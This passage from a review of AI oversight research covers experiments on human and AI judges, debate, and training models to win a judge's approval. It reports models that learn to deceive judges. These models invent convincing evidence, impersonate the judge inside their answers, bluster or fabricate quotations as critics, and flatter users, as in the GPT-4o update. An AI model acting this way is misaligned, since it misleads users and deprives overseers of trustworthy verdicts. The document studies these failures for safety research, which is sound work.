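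Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. Lack of knowledge probably contributed too. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Specialists thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for checking its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The research still had some value, since people's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But the experiment included only 12 wrong answers, and some of them may have been unusually hard to refute.

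A smaller experiment gives some support to the idea behind debate. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with an AI before answering questions. The AI alone scored 75%, while the people scored 69%, or 73% if they had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong.

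### Persuasive AI

Judges may also approve an answer because the AI argues well for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. For most of these conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader.

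Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

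The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

These results don't show that persuasive AI causes false approval, because the experiments had no answer key for the policies. Persuasion does harm if it helps wrong answers more than right ones. For example, if a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5. If persuasion raises those figures to 95% and 60%, the factor falls to about 1.6. If it raises only the approval of right answers, the factor rises slightly.

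Hackenburg and colleagues found signs that persuasion can help wrong answers gain acceptance. The number of claims an AI or human persuader made predicted the persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy, since their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false. These are correlations, and nobody paid the participants to find errors. A judge whose job is to check claims might do better, though Recchia and colleagues' participants had that job and still struggled.

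Among people who returned for a follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after a median of ten months. That is reassuring about public opinion but not about training on approval, because a developer would normally record the verdict soon after the judge reads the answer.

### Hearing both sides

In the persuasion experiments, nobody argued against the AI. Debate adds an equally persuasive opponent, and two experiments with human judges suggest that this helps.

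Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges, and chose 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. Each judge first decided whether a claim was true, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and then decided again. The AI systems could cite sources. The study ran 448 sessions with each method.

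Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements in five experiments about less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

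| Questions and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate made judges more accurate in both experiments, by 6.9 and 16.3 percentage points, but consultancy did not. The larger gain is partly due to a low starting point. In that experiment, 38 of the 92 judges were correct before the debate and 53 were correct after it. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance.

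Rahman and colleagues also found that judges' approval became a weaker sign of correctness after they talked with a single persuasive AI, the consultant. Before the conversation, judges agreed with the consultant's position in 62% of the sessions where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 84% and 63%. Agreement rose by similar amounts for right and wrong positions, so the ratio between the two rates fell from about 1.6 to 1.3. With debate, this ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.3.

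Much of debate's benefit came from keeping judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Among judges with mainstream views, this switch happened in 23% of sessions with a consultant, compared with 9% of debates. These judges' final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant, though debate improved their accuracy from 62% to 69%.

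Debate also made judges' confidence a better sign of whether they were right. When judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues gave a verdict on the same claim before and after a debate, they were right 61% of the time overall. The roughly 28% who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. Consultancy increased confidence without increasing accuracy.

Judges' confidence was not very accurate, even after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only a little better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, considerably worse.

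Doing better than consultancy is a modest achievement when the consultant is wrong half the time. In 2026 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with open consultancy using a leading AI model. Real AI systems usually give the answer they consider most likely, so open consultancy is the comparison a developer would need.

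### Rhetoric and speaking order

The debaters in those experiments did not try to exploit any particular weakness in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side does. They wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 judges hadn't read the stories and knew only what the debaters told them.

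In 64 of the debates, one side, sometimes the truthful one, used a rhetorical strategy: making longer arguments, using impressive jargon, committing logical fallacies, or tying later arguments to the first impression it had given. Both sides had to use facts from the story.

The strategies shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four strategies ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had kept a manipulated debate only if the strategy changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. The strategies might have a smaller effect in debates that were not selected this way.

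Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues reduced this effect by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders. Swapping the order keeps either side from gaining an advantage on average, but the order may still lead individual judges to get a debate wrong.

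Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with the gains from debate. If judges would choose the right side 60% of the time in an ordinary debate, a shift of 8.6 points would raise this to about 69% when the truthful side uses the strategy and lower it to about 51% when its opponent does. Judges could still be more accurate than before they heard the debate. Liu and colleagues didn't record verdicts before the debates or test a consultant, so their experiment can't show whether the debates helped.

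Liu and colleagues showed that judges reward something other than truth. In training, both debaters might learn strategies that exploit this, and the effects might cancel out. But the researchers tested only debates in which one side used these strategies, and they instructed the AI to do so, so it remains unclear how often the strategies would appear without instruction.

Judges who noticed the strategy seem to have resisted it better. The 30% of eligible judges who correctly identified the manipulating side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. The judges who cited physical evidence may have been more careful in general, so telling everyone to focus on it might raise accuracy by less than that difference. On an open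 question, it may also be unclear which kind of evidence deserves the most attention.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also grouped their human judges' verdicts and counted them as votes. Simple majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with people.

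Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Individual judges in the same experiments were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added only about four points. Even if three such judges erred independently, their majority would be right just 67% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't help either, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

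Discussion did make some juries of AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false belief about the subject, and had them discuss each debate in groups of three or seven. In groups of three, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it 17.7% of the time. The pattern was similar in groups of seven. Requiring a consensus made groups of three less accurate than before the discussion.

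In juries that combined different AI models, outnumbered judges changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. In groups of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models caused these results. Carro and colleagues did not find that human judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

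Adding more AI judges may help very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model to judge each pair of answers several times and measured the correlation $\rho$ between its errors. A value of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the judgments are always right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models they tested on one dataset and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models.

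To predict a jury's accuracy, Yang and colleagues give each question its own probability $q$ that a judge will get it right. For judges with average accuracy $p$, this probability follows a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

When $\rho$ is high, most values of $q$ are close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the judges give the same verdict. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. With $\rho = 0.7$, the same formula gives less than 71%.

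Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those corrected with the formula were off by less than one. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. The models had the same prompt, and they may have learned similar things in training.

### Combining human and AI judgement

People and AI systems might work better together if they make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI had lied and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They used the most common of three people's answers to each question.

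The groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI (a Claude Sonnet model) was right 65.3% of the time. Their mistakes differed enough that someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Human and AI errors had a correlation of about 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of two AI models from different companies.

AI assistance removed much of this advantage. In one method, people chose among three candidate answers from the AI, each with a short explanation. Out of every 1,000 questions, the AI alone got about 347 wrong. Unassisted people answered 127 of those correctly, but assisted people answered only about 71 correctly. Assisted people did better than unassisted people on the questions the AI had answered correctly, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A method that split questions into smaller ones raised overall accuracy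 to 64.5%, but people again corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than they did without assistance.

So a person's approval can become less informative even when the person becomes more accurate. If the AI's help leads people to make the AI's mistakes, their agreement with it provides little additional evidence. Shi and colleagues did not run a randomised experiment, so their comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the change. But the result fits what Recchia and colleagues found when people read GPT-4's answer before doing their own research. Asking for a person's verdict first, or supplying evidence without the AI's verdict, might work better, though Shi and colleagues tested neither.

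The researchers tested ways to decide whether to trust the people or the AI on each question, mostly by comparing their confidence. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always relying on whichever of the two was more accurate overall. People could correct many of the AI's errors, but this was of little use without a way to tell which ones.

### Debate with AI judges

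A developer may also want a weaker AI to judge debates between stronger ones, but the results so far are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, though not significantly. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

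Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second AI agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, so neither AI had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

Elasky and colleagues tested five combinations of models, and the second AI, the critic, helped in three of them. In those three, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejections hardly changed. The researchers consider false approvals the more harmful error in training.

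Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it could read the critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges had checked the solution for itself in at least 67% of those it reached without a critic, but in at most 31% of those with one.

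Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first comment. Further replies made no measurable difference to the verdicts, so a single critique may be enough for tasks like these, though perhaps not for a long argument where finding the mistake takes several rounds. Elasky and colleagues tested only five combinations of models, so the conditions they identified are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule.

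### From known answers to open questions

Every accuracy figure in these experiments comes from questions with known answers, so applying the results to open questions is an inference. That inference is stronger for judges' failures than for their successes, because people who can't recognise a mistake that a specialist could explain to them will probably not do better when no specialist can explain it.

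In the debates, one side always had the right answer. On an open question, both debaters may be wrong, or the best answer may be that nobody knows. An experiment that offers judges only a right answer and a wrong one can't show whether they would approve of an answer that says nobody knows.

The truthful debaters also had good evidence. Scientists had already published the findings behind the COVID-19 claims, and Carro and colleagues think the facts in their debates were probably in the models' training data. An AI arguing for continental drift in 1928 would have been right but had no sea-floor surveys to cite. Debate may help judges mainly by giving them facts that somebody already knows.

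Some of the improvements also require measurements that nobody can make on an open question. A developer can test whether a critic is better than the judge, or whether confident judges deserve more weight, only on questions with known answers. The developer then has to assume, as with judges' track records, that the new questions are similar to the ones used in the test.

How reasonable this is depends on the question. Checking a program or a logic puzzle resembles checking a finished proof, so Elasky and colleagues' results may apply fairly well to proofs. The COVID-19 claims are closer to evidence questions, but later research can make the evidence on such a claim much clearer than it was while people were still arguing about it. None of the experiments tested forecasts of events that had not yet happened. The policy proposals that Hackenburg and colleagues used come closest to value questions,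 but the researchers could measure only how far an AI moved people's views on them, not whether it moved people towards the right answer.

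## Experiments that train AI to win a judge's approval

Most experiments on advice and debate don't train the AI on the judges' verdicts. Such training could make its answers more accurate or only more convincing, and the example of 100 answers didn't settle which. To find out, researchers train a model to win a judge's approval on questions with known answers. They keep the correct answers out of the training and use them only to count the judge's mistakes.

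### More convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in training AI to win the approval of human judges. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test, of which there were about 34.

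For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, the other on choices that users of the website Chatbot Arena had made between chatbots' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a typical human check by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with human judges (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (0.63).

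After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
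| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges were not simply facing harder questions. After training with the reward model in the first row, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

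The judges put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes for the reading answers and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of those tests.

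When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the correct answers instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people much less often. So the training method could teach the tasks, and flaws in the rewards probably made the errors more convincing.

Judges with more time might have caught more errors, and both models were small, with 7 billion weights each. But developers also collect many ratings from people who spend only about a minute on each answer. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on their model, though it worked almost perfectly on one that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

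### Errors that fool other judges

The same pattern appeared in later experiments with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learn to prefer the answers it had approved. Zhou limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The approval rate for its answers rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

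A Gemma model that took no part in the training approved 76% of the model's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, so the model had learned more than how to exploit its own quirks as a judge. When judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, the share of wrong answers approved still rose from 44% to 55%. Requiring several judges to agree therefore gives limited protection, because training can exploit errors that the judges share.

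The approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and after training the approval rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 percentage points. The gap can be much larger on hard questions, and open questions are often the hardest.

Zhou cut false approvals from 72% to 1% by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout. This worked because the judge could solve most of these problems. It usually can't solve an open question, so it would also reject right answers that it hadn't found itself.

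### Agreement as a source of reward

Training on approval can also teach an AI to agree with its users. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model endorses a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in the model.

Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The reward model learns this preference and gives agreeable answers higher scores. In an idealised version of RLHF, training then changes the probability of each answer according to its reward $r$:

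$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers score one point more than corrections because raters prefer them 73% of the time. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 76% if it is 2 and 96% if it is 4. If corrections scored one point more instead, agreement would fall to 14% even with a $\beta$ of 1.

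Whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on whether answers that agree with the user score higher than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

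They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Developers can apply it only if they know which beliefs are false. On an open question, penalizing all agreement would also punish the AI for agreeing with users who are right.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

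OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback".

OpenAI was also misled by users' approval when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped to cause the sycophancy, so a test based on that approval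 was unlikely to reveal it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company calls this explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the user ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment. It fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, as ChatGPT's users do.

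### Training with a critic

Debate might prevent this kind of failure by rewarding a second AI for finding the errors. Early attempts to train debaters assigned each one a side to argue, often the wrong one. An earlier project had failed to make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement.

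In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the AI choose its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

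In ordinary training, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In debate training, the same model also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the judge decides. The judge gives eight separate verdicts each time. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of verdicts that favour her, and Bob's is $1 - r$, so if six favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Bob therefore gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if it is correct.

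The correct answers played no part in either kind of training. Kenton and colleagues used them only to measure how often Alice was right and how well the judge could tell. For the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{d\,(1-d)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge approves, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it approves. Of all the answers, $c$ is the share that are right and $d$ is the share that the judge approves. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

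Suppose half of 100 answers are right, and a judge approves 45 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between approval and correctness is then 0.70. If Alice learns to win approval for 40 of the wrong answers instead of 10, the MCC falls to 0.14, even though approval rises from 55% to 85%. If Bob instead persuades the judge to reject 30 of the 45 right answers it had approved, the MCC falls to 0.12. A drop in the MCC can therefore reveal judge hacking by either side.

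Without debate, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer. Alice's highest accuracy on problems that the training had not used was also higher:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no debate | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts after debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers gives a rough upper limit for what a judge's verdicts could achieve. Kenton and colleagues report how much of the gap to that limit debate closed:

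$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%.$$

The improvement is only about two percentage points. The 45% figure is also uncertain, because Kenton and colleagues trained only one model on the true answers, compared with three without debate and four with it. If the true upper limit were 75.9%, the low end of its estimated range, debate would have closed about 66% of the gap.

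Approval was also quite a good target at first, even without debate. Alice reached 72.6%, well above what the judge could achieve alone. A judge can therefore teach a model to solve problems that the judge can't, at least for a while and on problems like these.

### When to stop training

Without debate, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With debate, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

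This stability matters more than the two extra points, because on an open question a developer sees the reward but not the accuracy. The developer can't tell from the reward when accuracy has peaked, and so has no good way to choose the version of the model that was right most often. A method with a slightly lower peak could be the better choice if its accuracy didn't fall afterwards.

Alice's behavior when trained without debate shows how the fall could happen. She began inserting comments written as if by the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also took shortcuts, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

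In debate, Alice still took shortcuts but stopped impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate kept the judge accurate. Slower training could be part of the reason, because they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. But slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak, and neither player seemed to be improving much late in training.

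Two simpler remedies failed. In the first, the judge saw two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, much as human raters do in RLHF. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster than one that saw a single solution. In the second, Alice had to write each solution in short numbered steps, which led to a lower peak and a faster decline.

A model that learns to fool a judge on a few questions may also be able to fool it on many others, whereas mathematical skill may be harder to reuse. When the model trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on many problems, while each problem may need different mathematics.

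### The critic can hack the judge too

In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long critiques. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main results come from debates that limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

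Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. He often pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. Early in training he often said that a solution was right, but later he rarely did. Most versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them because that earned more reward.

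Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so they think it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as his attacks improve that answer. But limiting his tricks could also limit his good arguments. For example, a 150-word limit may be too short for him to explain a subtle error in a long solution.

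In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only Bob, using the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. An AI can therefore recognise a correct answer and still have trouble winning the judge's approval for it.

To test an even weaker judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate again, and her own accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. But she also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

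In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and others (2026) found that the solver became more accurate during training while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in strong language whether or not they were wrong. In longer debates, it sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in its last turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving, perhaps because the judge was still more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one.

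These results differ less than they seem to. In both experiments, debate training raised the solver's accuracy and the critic learned to bluster. But Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's accuracy stable with word limits, and Wells and colleagues did not. The tasks also differed. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems that their model couldn't yet solve.

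### What sets the pace of judge hacking

A developer might hope to avoid judge hacking by using a judge much stronger than the model being trained. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asks whether the speed and extent of the hacking depend on this gap in ability or on the judge itself.

Wang trained two small models on school mathematics, without debate, using 12 combinations of model and judge. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged. The judge's approval of new answers rose in every combination where Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose by more than about four percentage points. With one judge, for example, approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

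Wang measured how many training steps each judge took to get halfway from its initial false approval rate to approving every wrong answer. For a judge that starts at 20%, the halfway point is 60%. A judge 6.3 times the size of the model in training reached its halfway point after about 26 steps. A larger and more accurate judge, only 4.9 times the size of its model, took about 90 steps. If a wider size gap protected a judge, the first judge should have taken longer.

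Better judges also tended to be hacked less, with a correlation of −0.69 between a judge's quality and the extent of the hacking. Wang measured quality before training, as the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. But 12 combinations are too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap, especially on the speed of the hacking. The only judge smaller than the model it judged solved problems about as well as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker.

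Size alone did not protect a judge from being fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion weights, the best was fooled less than half as much as the worst, but even the best ended up approving about half of the wrong answers. One of these answers correctly gave the numbers of pictures three people drew as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge was probably the reason it hadn't improved when trained to win the judge's approval. The smaller model didn't clearly improve on the true answers either, so its lack of progress with the judge may have had other causes.

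Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. This may explain why Wang's models learned so little from approval, while Alice improved a good deal before her accuracy declined. Better judges seem to delay and reduce judge hacking, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find the flaws in any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent".

### When the judge is a person and the task is fuzzy

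Debate training has produced its best results with an AI judge and mathematics problems that have a single correct answer. Alice and Bob needed eight verdicts on every solution, far more than human judges could supply over a full training run. Some AI agent tasks also produce millions of tokens, too many for a person to read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect AI systems to act as judges, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the method. People would still need to notice when the AI judge was wrong.

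Human judges may also have different weaknesses. They would probably notice a solution that impersonated the judge, which was the trick Alice used most. But the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed invented evidence and subtle reasoning errors, and those tricks would work just as well on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to weighing evidence. It used 1,221 cases based on historical London criminal trials, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model played the prosecutor, and a larger AI played a juror who reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was essentially how far it raised that probability over three turns.

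Training made the prosecutor much more persuasive. With a sceptical juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, one version raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. It also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six, although nobody had told it to lie. Both invented evidence and honest methods such as logical argument were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between them.

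The trained models also became worse at recognising invented claims, even when Wei and colleagues questioned them outside their role as prosecutor. Asking such a model about its own evidence may therefore not reveal that it invented some. The most effective remedy combined examples of honest persuasion, advice on acceptable methods and a penalty for dishonest ones. The penalty was possible because an AI could compare each claim with the list of evidence. Open questions have no complete list of evidence, though a developer can still check whether the studies an answer cites exist.

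This prosecutor had to argue for conviction in every case and had no opponent, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the AI could choose its answer or faced a critic. Debate should help against invented evidence, since a critic would gain by exposing it. It would probably help less when every fact is right but the answer gives some of them too much weight. A critic with 150 words could name one badly designed study, but might not have room to explain how an assumption affects forty studies.

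Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be harder to detect on tasks without an objective answer. They also had correct answers while developing their method, so they could see that the judge was getting worse and that word limits prevented this. Without correct answers, a developer might notice that Bob was winning nearly every debate, but would find it harder to tell whether a new rule had made Alice more accurate or only more convincing.

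Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, in place of correct answers. It could catch mistakes that only the weaker judge makes, but it would miss any that both share. In Zhou's experiment, a judge more than three times the size of the trained model approved 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards.

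## AI answers to questions that were open

The training experiments used questions with known answers, but AI systems have also answered open questions. People had no known answers to compare these with, so they used other methods to decide whether to accept them, ranging from an AI judge's assessment to a computer check of every logical step.

### Five hundred unanswered questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about 3 million questions and used fixed rules to keep the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had attracted enough views and votes. AI models then removed those that seemed vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively, which left 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, most of them about mathematics and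 science.

This selection limits what the test can show. A filter that requires an objective, verifiable answer should remove value questions and many evidence questions. Some of the remaining questions may have been open only because few people had tried to answer them. For example, a reader who wants the title of a half-remembered science fiction novel may only need a better search.

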